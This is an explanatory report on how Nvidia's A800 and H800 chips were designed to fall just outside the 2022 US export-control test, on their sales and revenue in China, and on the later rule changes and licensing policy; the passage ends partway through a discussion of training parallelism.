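# Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips and the 2022 US export controls

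## The 2022 rule and how the two chips were designed to fall outside it

The A800 and H800 are data-centre chips that Nvidia made for customers in China. They have slower connections to other chips than the versions Nvidia sold elsewhere, the A100 (2020) and H100 (2022). In August 2022 the US government began to require a licence for sales of the A100 and H100 to China, and in October it said it would deny most applications by default. The A800 and H800 needed no licence, and Nvidia sold them in China until new controls covered both in October 2023, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported.

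All four chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Nvidia first built GPUs to draw video-game images, which requires doing the same simple calculation on many numbers at once. Training an AI model requires the same kind of calculation. A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts repeatedly to improve the model's output. Almost all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU can do hundreds of trillions of arithmetic operations per second.

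Even so, one chip is not enough to train a large model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes, and an A100 holds at most 80. A single A100 running at its peak speed would also need about 30 years to do the calculations for training GPT-3. Developers therefore divide the work among hundreds or thousands of chips. These chips have to exchange partial results throughout training, and any chip waiting for data does no useful work.

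Engineers call the links that carry this traffic the interconnect. A typical Nvidia server holds eight GPUs and has two kinds of link. NVLink, Nvidia's own design, joins the GPUs to one another, while PCIe, an industry standard, joins each GPU to the server's central processor and network cards. A network such as InfiniBand then joins the servers. NVLink is by far the fastest of these. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on H800s, which have a slowed-down NVLink. Even so, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) lists NVLink at 200 gigabytes per second (GB/s) and each network card at 50 GB/s in those servers.

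### Why the United States restricted these chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), or BIS, which writes and enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department, gave its reasons for the controls in the rule it released on 7 October 2022. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to run autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. BIS also cited weapons design and testing, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and AI tools that monitor and track citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

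BIS argued that the Chinese government's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to remove barriers between the armed forces and civilian research and industry, made it harder to tell which goods would end up in military use. That is a reason to control the chip itself, regardless of who in China wants to buy it, as the October 2022 rule did.

Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, set out two aims that are in tension over how broad the control should be. Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS, told companies that the United States would no longer settle for a "relative" advantage in advanced chips and wanted "as large of a lead as possible". But she also said that BIS had drawn the measures narrowly to disrupt commerce as little as possible. The test for chips reflects the second aim more than the first.

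### The August 2022 letter

The restriction applied to Nvidia six weeks before it became a public rule. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it what exporters call an "is informed" letter. On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, for any future export of the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong or Russia, according to the company statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. The stated purpose was to address the risk of military use or diversion to military users (finanzen.at, 2022). Nvidia disclosed the letter to investors on 31 August and estimated that about $400 million of that quarter's expected sales were at risk.

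The August 2022 letter also covered future Nvidia chips. According to Converge Digest's summary of Nvidia's filing, a chip would need a licence if its peak performance and chip-to-chip data transfer were both at or above thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100". A chip with all of the A100's computing power but a slower interconnect would therefore not need a licence, and Nvidia later used this design for the A800.

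### The 3A090 test

The October 2022 rule made the requirement general and public. BIS added an entry, 3A090, to the US control list, with effect from 21 October. A chip fell under it only if it met two conditions together:

- Its transfer rate was 600 GB/s or more. The transfer rate is all the data that the chip can send and receive per second, over every input and output, to or from other chips except volatile memory.
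- Its processing score was 4,800 or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions (TOPS), multiplied by the bit length of each operation.

The second condition multiplies the number of operations per second by the bit length because chips process short numbers faster than long ones. Without the multiplication, the figure would depend on which bit length the maker chose to advertise. In BIS's example, 600 TOPS at 8 bits and 300 TOPS at 16 bits both come to 4,800. If a chip's score differs from one kind of arithmetic to another, the highest score counts.

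The first condition excludes data transferred to and from volatile memory, the working memory that sits beside the processor. An A800 module exchanges data with its own memory at about 2,000 GB/s, so if BIS had counted that traffic, Nvidia could not have brought the chip under 600 GB/s by changing NVLink.

In the rule's technical notes, BIS used the highest figures that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so whether a chip is covered depends on its published specifications rather than its measured speed. BIS also counted only "dense" arithmetic. Recent Nvidia chips can skip some of the zeros in a suitably prepared model, a feature called sparsity, and Nvidia advertises a doubled speed for it. That figure has to be halved when checking a chip against 3A090.

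A chip that met both conditions could go to China only with a licence, and BIS reviewed most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials would refuse unless the applicant persuaded them otherwise. In practice, Nvidia could hardly sell such chips in China at all, but it could freely sell chips that did not meet both conditions.

### The four chips against the test

Most of the numbers come from product guides by the server maker Lenovo. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists the A800 at 624 TOPS for 8-bit arithmetic and gives its only difference from the A100 as NVLink speed, which is 400 GB/s instead of 600 GB/s. Nvidia's datasheet for a workstation version of the A800 also lists 400 GB/s.

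The H100 and H800 each come as a module and as a card, which differ in speed. The module, which Nvidia calls SXM, sits on a server board with NVLink built in, while the card plugs into an ordinary server. The figures for the H100 are from Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H100 PCIe Gen5 GPUs*, and those for the H800 card are from Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H800 PCIe Gen5 GPUs*. The H800 module's NVLink rate comes from DeepSeek. Its PCIe and 8-bit figures are inferred from the H100 module, because DeepSeek names only two differences between the chips, in NVLink and in 64-bit arithmetic.

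| Chip | NVLink (GB/s) | PCIe (GB/s) | Transfer rate (GB/s) | 8-bit TOPS, dense | Processing score | Licence needed under 3A090? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 600 | 64 | 664 | 624 | 4,992 | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 64 | 464 | 624 | 4,992 | No |
| H100 module | 900 | 128 | 1,028 | 1,979 | 15,832 | Yes |
| H800 module | 400 | 128 | 528 | 1,979 | 15,832 | No |
| H100 card | 600 | 128 | 728 | 1,513 | 12,104 | Yes |
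| H800 card | 400 | 128 | 528 | 1,513 | 12,104 | No |

The table adds PCIe to NVLink because 3A090 covers "all inputs and outputs", and PCIe carries data to and from chips other than memory. News reports usually compared the NVLink figures alone. Both methods give the same result for every chip here, but counting PCIe leaves a smaller margin. With PCIe included, NVLink had to stay below 536 GB/s on the A800 and below 472 GB/s on the H800. Nvidia set it at 400 GB/s on both chips.

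Nvidia did not reduce the 8-bit computing power of any of the Chinese versions. 3A090 applied only to chips that met both of its conditions, so a chip with a transfer rate under 600 GB/s fell outside it regardless of its processing score. The H800 module was therefore not covered, even though its score was more than three times the threshold.

Nvidia could have reduced the chips' computing power instead of slowing their links. For the A100 this would have been the smaller change, because its score is only 4 per cent above the threshold. The H100 would have had to lose 60 to 70 per cent of its computing power, depending on the version, which would have left it slightly below the older A100. Slower links worked for both generations, which may be why Nvidia chose them, although the A800 came first and the company could have treated it differently.

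### The H800's link speed and its other cut

Published accounts give different NVLink rates for the H800. When Reuters reported the chip's existence in March 2023, it cited a source in the Chinese chip industry who put the transfer rate at about half the H100's. Some of the trade press then gave 300 GB/s, while other listings gave 400 GB/s.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that NVLink bandwidth on the H800 module was cut from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s, so "about half" is a fair description. The paper is the best evidence because it comes from engineers who ran a cluster of just over two thousand of these chips and had to plan their software around the limit. Lenovo's guide also lists 400 GB/s for the H800 card. The 300 GB/s figure probably came from halving the wrong number, the H100 card's 600 GB/s.

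DeepSeek's paper also gives NVLink's bandwidth as 200 GB/s, of which its engineers could use about 160. The 200 GB/s figure describes the same link but counts traffic in one direction only, as is usual when comparing NVLink with a network card. The transfer rate in 3A090 covers both directions, so the figure to compare with the threshold is 400 GB/s.

Nvidia made one other, far deeper cut to the H800, reducing its 64-bit arithmetic speed. The H100 card reaches 26 trillion 64-bit operations per second without its matrix units and 51 trillion with them. Lenovo Press lists the H800 card at 0.8 trillion for both. Scientists use 64-bit numbers for simulations in physics and engineering, where small rounding errors build up. AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so the cut barely affects it. The A800 kept the 64-bit speed of the A100.

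DeepSeek's engineers attributed both cuts to "regulatory compliance", but the H800 didn't need the 64-bit cut to fall outside 3A090, because its lower transfer rate was enough. The 64-bit cut was more likely a response to another part of the October 2022 rule, in which BIS restricted chips destined for supercomputers in China. Kendler described the threshold as 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) at 64 bits within a specified physical volume. At peak rate, reaching that speed would take just under 2,000 H100 cards or 125,000 H800 cards. With the cut, a Chinese company could build a very large AI cluster that didn't legally count as a "supercomputer".

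### When Nvidia designed the chips

The A800 became public on 7 November 2022, after Reuters noticed Chinese computer sellers advertising it. *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the chip "went into production in Q3". That could mean the calendar quarter, which ended on 30 September, a week before BIS released the October 2022 rule, or Nvidia's own third quarter, which ended on 30 October, three weeks after the release.

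Other evidence favours an early start. In late September, the Chinese outlet Caixin reported that Nvidia was looking at alternatives for its Chinese clients that would "fulfill most of the needs in China", according to TechNode (2022). Only the August 2022 letter was in force at that point. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* says that the restrictions reduced revenue in the quarter to 30 October, and that sales of "alternative products into China" largely made up for the reduction.

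The commentary does not name the A800, and the spokesperson had called that chip "another" alternative to the A100, so some of those sales may have been of other products. Even on the later reading of "Q3", Nvidia would have had only 23 days after the rule's release to choose a modified chip and put it into production. A week after that, server makers were already offering machines with the A800. It is much more likely that Nvidia began the A800 in response to the August 2022 letter, which had stated that both conditions had to be met, and that the public rule then confirmed limits the company already knew.

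The timing of the H800 is clearer. Nvidia only started shipping the H100 in the quarter that ended in October 2022, and the Chinese version became public the following March, five months after BIS had published the test. By 26 May 2023, Nvidia had told investors in a quarterly report that it had sold both the A800 and the H800 in China as products "not subject to the license requirements".

In the November statement to Reuters, Nvidia's spokesperson said that the A800 met the government's test "and cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second part mattered legally because the first condition of 3A090 applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" a transfer rate of 600 GB/s or more. If Nvidia had slowed the A100 with a software setting that a buyer could undo, the chip would still have needed a licence, whatever its speed on delivery. The A800 was therefore outside the control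 only if its limit was permanent. Nvidia did not say in the statement how it had made the limit permanent. The company declined to tell Lee whether it had consulted the Commerce Department about the chip, and the department declined to comment.

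## Sales in China and what Nvidia disclosed about revenue

Server makers, which build GPUs into machines they sell to data centre operators, were the first to offer the A800 in China. In November 2022 Lee found two major server makers, Inspur and H3C, advertising servers with the chip, and a distributor called OmniSky had posted its specifications. One of the servers had earlier been advertised with the A100, so the maker had apparently put the new chip into an existing product.

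When Nvidia confirmed in March 2023 that the H800 existed, a spokesman said that the cloud-computing units of Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters that young Chinese start-ups building language models could look forward to "excellent cloud capabilities" from the three companies. Because cloud companies rent out computing time, a start-up could train a model on H800s without ordering any, so a list of buyers leaves out many users.

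ByteDance, which owns TikTok, may have been the largest buyer. TechPowerUp, citing the Chinese outlet Jitwei, reported that by the middle of 2023 ByteDance had ordered $1 billion of Nvidia products that year, about as much as all of China spent on similar Nvidia products in 2022. The order was reportedly a mix of H800s and A100s, and ByteDance had probably ordered the A100s before the August 2022 letter. The $1 billion figure is third-hand and therefore uncertain.

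### The $5 billion of orders

The best-known figure is the $5 billion of Nvidia chips that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered, as the Financial Times reported in August 2023. According to Malay Mail's (2023) summary, the total covered two years of deliveries. Data Center Dynamics gives a separate figure from the report only for ByteDance.

| Buyer | Delivery year | Chips | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
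| All four companies | 2023 | About 100,000 A800s | $1 billion |
| All four companies | 2024 | GPUs, no number given | $4 billion |
| ByteDance alone (part of the $4 billion) | 2024 | Almost 70,000 A800s | About $700 million |

Both A800 orders averaged about $10,000 per chip. The 100,000 A800s due in 2023 were about fifty times as many as the H800s in the cluster DeepSeek used for V3.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Companies Spend $5 Billion on Nvidia GPUs for AI Projects* describes the $4 billion in purchases as A800s. At $10,000 each, that would be 400,000 chips. That seems like a lot for a chip based on a 2020 design, and some of the money was probably for H800s.

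Tom's Hardware also treats ByteDance's earlier $1 billion as the first part of the $5 billion, but the two reports differ on both the buyers and the chips. The earlier report described one company buying A100s and H800s, while the Financial Times attributed $1 billion of A800s to four companies. If both reports were right, Chinese internet companies had ordered at least $2 billion of chips for delivery in 2023.

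The companies hurried to order because they were all building language models after the success of ChatGPT and feared that the US government would restrict the A800 next. A Baidu employee told the Financial Times that the company could not train any such model without Nvidia's chips. *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* (Qian, 2023) cites experts who thought ordering early would help because new export controls generally do not affect confirmed orders, but this turned out to be wrong two months later.

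Some of the $4 billion may not have been stockpiling, though. A developer of language models told Qian that GPUs would stay scarce for another one to two years, which gave buyers a reason to order well ahead. Nvidia did not confirm the $5 billion, but said that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on data-centre equipment and often order many months in advance.

### The orders Nvidia could not deliver

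On 17 October 2023 BIS announced the rule that extended export controls to the A800 and H800. The rule was due to take effect in mid-November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that it applied to both chips immediately.

Lim (2023), in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia had already completed its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to ship some of the 2024 orders before the deadline. Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu had placed large orders for 2024. These totalled more than $5 billion, and Nvidia might have to cancel them.

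The Financial Times's $5 billion total in August covered 2023 and 2024 together, so only its $4 billion for 2024 is comparable to the Wall Street Journal's $5 billion. The $1 billion difference may come from orders placed after August, or the two newspapers may have counted different companies.

Asked about the report, a Nvidia spokesperson told Lim that the company was working to allocate its advanced chips to customers in the United States and elsewhere. This statement leaves unclear whether Nvidia formally cancelled the Chinese orders or offered those customers other products. But Nvidia could hardly have filled the orders with A800s and H800s, because the government's notice left only six days for early deliveries, and the following February its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that the company had received no licence to ship restricted products to China (Lim, 2024, *Nvidia's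 China sales are down to a 'mid-single-digit percentage'*).

The four internet companies probably ended 2023 with the roughly 100,000 A800s they had ordered for that year, plus an unknown number of H800s. ByteDance already had 10,000 Nvidia GPUs in August. The orders for 2024 were worth at least four times as much as the A800 order for 2023, so most of the stockpile the companies had tried to build never arrived.

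### Nvidia's disclosures from August 2022 to February 2024

Nvidia's disclosures contain both forecasts and revenue. Revenue is firmer evidence because Nvidia records it for products it has supplied. Orders can be cancelled, and an estimate of sales at risk may never turn into a loss.

In August 2022, Nvidia disclosed that $400 million of forecast sales in China were at risk, equal to roughly 10 per cent of its data-centre revenue of $3.8 billion in the previous quarter. This figure was closer to a worst case than to an expected loss because, according to the filing quoted by Tom's Hardware, Nvidia would lose these sales only if customers rejected its alternative products, or if the government refused licences or took too long to grant them.

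Kress told investors on 16 November 2022 that alternative products had "largely offset" that expected loss (Insider Monkey, *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2022). Kress gave no figure for either the lost sales or the replacement sales. If "largely" means more than half and the original estimate was accurate, the net loss was below $200 million. Some of the replacement sales may have been of the A30, a slower Nvidia chip that Tom's Hardware had suggested in August as a substitute for the A100.

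Weak demand was a bigger problem for Nvidia in China that quarter. Kress reported $702 million of inventory charges and attributed them largely to lower data-centre demand in China. A company takes such charges when it expects to sell stock for less than it cost or not at all. Kress said Chinese demand was soft "more broadly", apart from the restrictions. Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue fell 6 per cent to $3.6 billion in the next quarter, the first full quarter in which the A800 was publicly on sale.

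Nvidia later sold some of its A100-generation products. In the quarter ending in October 2023, it reversed $239 million of earlier charges, mostly on that generation, after selling inventory it had written down or settling commitments to buy more. It did not disclose where it sold the products.

Demand for AI chips had soared by 17 October 2023, when BIS announced the new rule. Nvidia (2023) told investors that day that it expected no "near-term meaningful impact" on its results, citing strong demand worldwide. Nvidia could have made this forecast even if its sales in China were large, provided it could sell those chips elsewhere.

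On 21 November 2023, Nvidia wrote in its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results* that sales to China and other destinations affected by US export controls had "consistently contributed approximately 20-25% of Data Center revenue over the past few quarters". Data-centre revenue was $14.51 billion in the quarter to October, so that share would be about $2.9 billion to $3.6 billion.

Nvidia expected these sales to "decline significantly" in the following quarter, but it expected growth in other regions to more than make up for the decline. King (2023) reported in *Nvidia warns that sales to destinations like China* that Kress said Nvidia's forecast of about $20 billion in revenue for that quarter would have been higher without the rule.

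In February 2024 Kress said that China had fallen to a "mid-single-digit percentage" of data-centre revenue and would stay at about that level in the next quarter. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results* gives data-centre revenue of $18.40 billion for the quarter to January. If "mid-single-digit" means 4 to 6 per cent, China accounted for about $0.7 billion to $1.1 billion of that.

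The table applies Nvidia's percentages to each quarter after January 2023. It uses the 20–25 per cent range for the quarter to April 2023, which assumes that "the past few quarters" included that quarter.

| Quarter to | Data-centre revenue | Nvidia's percentage | Rough value | What the percentage covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | $4.3 billion | 20–25% | $0.9–1.1 billion | Newly restricted products, China and other affected destinations |
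| July 2023 | $10.3 billion | 20–25% | $2.1–2.6 billion | The same |
| October 2023 | $14.5 billion | 20–25% | $2.9–3.6 billion | The same |
| January 2024 | $18.4 billion | About 5% | About $0.9 billion | All data-centre products, China only |

The affected destinations' share of data-centre revenue was stable while that revenue more than tripled between the quarters ending in April and October 2023, so sales to them must have roughly tripled as well. While the A800 and H800 were legal to sell, Nvidia's business in these markets grew about as fast as it did elsewhere. This is evidence that Chinese customers found the chips well worth buying, but weaker evidence of how well the chips performed, because these customers could not legally import the faster versions without a licence.

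Nvidia's data-centre sales to China fell after October, but the last two rows of the table measure different things. The 5 per cent covers all data-centre sales to China and nowhere else. The 20–25 per cent also counts sales to other places that needed licences under the new rule, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, which makes the fall in China look larger than it was. But it leaves out data-centre products that Nvidia could still sell freely in China, which makes the fall look smaller. Nvidia confirmed the fall, writing that data-centre sales to China had "declined significantly".

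Nvidia was also right that other customers would make up for the decline. Total data-centre revenue rose by $3.9 billion in the quarter to January. If sales to China and the other affected destinations fell by $2 billion to $2.7 billion, sales elsewhere must have grown by roughly $6 billion.

### How much of the revenue came from the A800 and H800

Nvidia gives no separate revenue for the A800 or H800 in its commentaries on the quarters ending in October 2022, October 2023 and January 2024. It reports a single total for data centres, which includes networking equipment as well as GPUs.

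Nvidia's percentages give a rough upper limit on sales of A800s and H800s in China. Data-centre revenue from February to October 2023 was $29.1 billion, and 20–25 per cent of that is $5.8 billion to $7.3 billion. This amount also includes sales of other newly restricted chips, such as the L40S, and sales of A100s and H100s to the other affected countries. A800 and H800 sales in China were therefore lower, but it is hard to say by how much because Nvidia did not split the 20–25 per cent by product or destination.

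The $1 billion of A800s that the Financial Times reported for 2023 would account for only about a sixth of the upper limit. Other Chinese customers and earlier A800 deliveries would account for some of the difference, but the H800 probably accounts for more. Nvidia attributed its data-centre growth in the quarter to October 2023 largely to the H100's generation and wrote that sales of the A100's generation had declined. If China had kept buying mainly A800s, its share of revenue should have shrunk as sales shifted to the newer chips. Nvidia described the share as steady, so the H800 was probably outselling the A800 by the time the new rule stopped sales of both.

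## Compliance or evasion: the dispute and the October 2023 rule

The US government ended sales of the A800 and H800 by changing its rule, which would have been unnecessary if the chips had already needed a licence. The dispute is therefore less about legality than about whether designing a chip to fall just outside a control complies with it or defeats its purpose. Nvidia says it followed the rule. Critics say the chips gave China much of what the rule was meant to deny it. The rule can also be blamed, because its two conditions showed chip makers which feature they could give up.

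### Nvidia's case

Nvidia's legal argument is that the government published a test and the company sold chips that passed it. One commenter on the October 2022 rule argued that companies' own compliance programmes reduced the need for new controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) replied that such programmes are "designed to follow the rules as they are written" and cannot replace regulation. BIS meant this as a reason to regulate, but it also supports Nvidia's argument, because it implies that the government has to write a rule covering any chip it wants to keep out of China.

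Nvidia's other argument is about policy and applies even to chips that do need a licence. Jensen Huang, who ran the company until November 2026, told a podcaster in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The reasoning is that Chinese developers who cannot buy American chips will build their software around Chinese ones, and American companies will lose revenue that pays for research.

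In the quarter after the ban on the A800 and H800, Nvidia's sales to other customers more than made up for those it lost in China, so its results for that quarter give little support to the point about research.

The point about developers is harder to judge. When a commenter complained that the controls were helping Chinese suppliers, BIS answered that it had aimed at "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed and China did not make. That answer is weaker if China can make a substitute, and it had a partial one within weeks of the ban on the A800 and H800. In November 2023, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, placed Huawei's Ascend 910B between the A100 and the H100 in performance and reported that several large Chinese cloud companies were buying it.

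But events in 2026 suggest that American sales would not have been enough to keep China using American technology. After the United States began licensing the H200, a much better Nvidia chip, China refused most deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry. According to the same article, every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, so Chinese developers had apparently stayed with Nvidia even where they could not legally buy its products. Neither fact shows how fast Huawei would have grown if the United States had never restricted the A100.

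### The critics' case

Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who oversaw BIS, stated the opposing view most bluntly in a speech to a defence forum in California on 2 December 2023, with chip executives in the audience (Martin, 2023, *We cannot let China get these chips*). She singled out Nvidia and said that if a company were to "redesign a chip around a particular cut line" (the threshold in the rule) in a way that let China do AI, she would "control it the very next day". She accepted that the controls cost companies revenue, but said national security mattered more.

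Raimondo judged a chip by what it allowed its buyer to do. If the A800 and H800 could train nearly the same models as the A100 and H100, selling them defeated much of the purpose of the controls, regardless of their transfer rate. BIS reached this view in the October 2023 rule, writing that it had learned that "certain additional ICs" (integrated circuits, or chips) could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the chips it already controlled. It attributed this finding to open-source reporting, public comments and the intelligence community, but gave no figures with it.

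A company could fairly reply that it cannot plan around Raimondo's standard, because whether a chip "enables them to do AI" is a matter of degree, and many ordinary chips can do some AI. With a limit on transfer rate, it can look up the rate in a datasheet before spending money on a design.

BIS announced its new rule more than eleven months after the A800 became public, not the next day. Raimondo told the forum that BIS needed more than its $200 million budget, and writing a general rule does take time, especially when BIS has to respond to 43 sets of public comments. But the government could have sent Nvidia another letter, as it had in August 2022, and it did not do so until October 2023. Until then, it either tolerated the A800 and H800 or had not decided that they mattered.

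Members of Congress have also complained about lawful ways around the controls. Tang (2026) writes in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that many lawmakers consider the rules too weak and full of loopholes. The House has passed a bill written by Michael Lawler, a Republican representative from New York, to cover Chinese companies that rent American chips over the internet. Lawler called such rentals "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. One member of Congress, however, forwarded to BIS a constituent's complaint that the October 2022 rule was too broad and would damage American industry.

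### Whether the rule invited the design

The October 2022 test let Nvidia keep its chips' computing power and slow only the links between them. Companies will design up to any numerical limit, which is one defence of BIS, but the choice of limit determines which feature they have to give up. If BIS had limited the processing score alone, Nvidia might still have made a chip for the Chinese market, but it would have been far weaker than the H800.

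A vaguer rule would also have caused problems. Commenters told BIS that the October 2022 rule was already so complex that some companies would "over-comply" and give up legitimate trade. Others asked for a formula for the processing score, because the industry has no agreed definition of an "operation". These complaints support using clear numbers, but they don't justify covering only chips that met two conditions at once.

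The transfer-rate condition was probably meant to separate data-centre chips from gaming chips without BIS having to define either kind. Gaming chips can have high processing scores, but they usually lack fast links to other chips. When BIS dropped the condition, high-scoring consumer chips came under 3A090 and BIS had to write a licence exception for them, which supports this reading. The condition was a simple way to keep the control narrow, which was one of the aims Kendler had described in 2022.

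It is unclear whether officials foresaw the A800. They had chosen the two-part test deliberately, since it was already in the August 2022 letter. BIS says it consulted its technical advisory committees, which include people from industry, before issuing the October 2022 rule. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" a transfer rate of 600 GB/s, so its drafters had thought about chips that could run below their full speed. However, they may have meant that wording for a different product, chips whose circuits the buyer configures, which one commenter asked about.

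The evidence on the other side is BIS's statement that it "learned" after the rule took effect how well other chips could train models, though agencies have an obvious reason to describe a mistake as new information. The two kinds of evidence are consistent if officials knew that chips with slower links would stay legal but underestimated how useful those chips would be. That seems the most likely account, but neither the rule nor Raimondo's reported remarks confirm it.

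BIS itself described what had happened in fairly mild terms. In the October 2023 rule, it used "diversion" for controlled chips reaching China through third countries and "technical workarounds" for customers buying different chips to get the same computing power.

### How the October 2023 rule caught both chips

The new version of 3A090 has no transfer-rate condition. It uses the processing score, which BIS now called "total processing performance", and a second measure called performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. For data-centre chips, the thresholds work as follows:

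| Processing score | Performance density | Sales to China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Allowed if BIS is notified and does not object within 25 days |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | The same, if the score is below 4,800 |

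The first row alone is enough to restrict both of the chips Nvidia designed for China, so their slower links no longer exempt them. The A800 scores 4,992, the H800 card 12,104 and the H800 module 15,832.

In reply to a commenter who wanted the transfer rate defined more clearly, BIS wrote in the rule that it "retains this parameter" in the revised 3A090, but the thresholds it then set out do not include a transfer rate. The thresholds must be right, because the A800 and H800 would have stayed outside the control if the old transfer-rate condition were still in force, and the government told Nvidia that the control covered both.

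The limit on performance density addressed a different workaround, which neither chip had used. If the only limit were a score of 4,800, a maker could divide the H800 module's processor into four smaller chips, each scoring 3,958, and sell all four to the same customer. BIS wanted to prevent customers from buying "a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that would be equally powerful together. Dividing a chip reduces its score and its area by the same proportion, so its density stays the same. The H800's processor measures about 814 square millimetres, so the module and each quarter would have a density of about 19, and all four chips would still need a licence. The maker would have to divide the processor into ten pieces before each scored below 1,600, and the customer would then have ten times as many chips to connect.

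The A800's score is only just over the 4,800 limit, but the second row of the table also covers it under the density measure, because its processor has an area of about 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.0. If Nvidia had trimmed the score to just under 4,800, the density would have dropped to 5.8. The chip would then have moved to the third row, where Nvidia would have had to notify BIS and could have sold it only if BIS did not object.

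The notice that moved the rule's effective date for Nvidia from 17 November to 23 October 2023 covered its data-centre products with a score of 4,800 or more. Export Compliance Daily lists these as the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. The new test was wider than the old one and included the L40S, which Nvidia sold around the world. The L40S has no NVLink, so it had been outside the old rule without any redesign.

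A BIS spokesperson declined to explain the earlier date. The most likely reason was to prevent stockpiling. In the October 2023 rule, BIS had defended the quick start of the 2022 controls by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. Nvidia had billions of dollars of pending Chinese orders, so even a month's notice carried the same risk.

### The H20 and later licensing policy

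Nvidia answered with three more chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. It had samples by 9 November 2023, about three weeks after BIS announced the rule, and Patel and colleagues described the designs as "perfectly straddling the line" on performance and density. A large data-centre chip could now avoid the control only with a score below 2,400, less than a sixth of the H800 module's. The new rule forced a much deeper cut in training performance than the old one. But the same analysts calculated that one of the new chips would run a finished language model over 20 per cent faster than the H100. Running a model depends heavily on how quickly the chip can read from its memory, which BIS had not limited. Despite Raimondo's warning, the government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, and that summer it agreed to grant licences.

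President Trump went further on 8 December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government, JD Supra reported. The rule that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. Jeffrey Kessler, who headed BIS, said in a bureau release that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", an argument close to Nvidia's own.

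A chip of the H800's class would meet this policy's performance limits. The H800 module scores 15,832, and its memory runs at roughly half the permitted speed. But the H800 would almost certainly not qualify, because Nvidia made it for China. The policy covers only products that were already on sale in the United States, and the computing power shipped to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received of the same product, so a chip with no American customers could not be shipped at all. The full-speed H100, which BIS had barred in 2022, could meet these conditions more easily than the version Nvidia had slowed down to comply. Applicants still have to report the chip's transfer rate, but the policy sets no limit on it.

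In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H100 and H200 generation to China in its third quarter, but had stopped shipping them by mid-November, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That same week the US government turned to computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Tang reports that a new BIS rule requires overseas data centres serving Chinese companies to identify their end users, and adds licence requirements for chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

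## How much the slower links held back AI training

The A800 and H800 computed as fast as the A100 and H100 for AI work, so their main disadvantage was the time they spent waiting for data. That time depends on how much of a training job's traffic crosses NVLink and whether the chips can keep computing while the data moves.

### Which traffic used NVLink

NVLink, which joins chips in the same server, was the only link Nvidia slowed. Traffic between servers still ran over PCIe and InfiniBand at full speed. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* says that DeepSeek fitted each server with eight InfiniBand cards, one per chip, "to compensate" for the slower NVLink. But Nvidia's H100 servers also had eight cards of the same speed, so DeepSeek's network between servers was about as fast as an ordinary H100 cluster's.

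Developers have four main ways to divide training among chips, and they usually combine several of them:

- In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and trains on different text. The groups combine their adjustments to the parameters once per training step.
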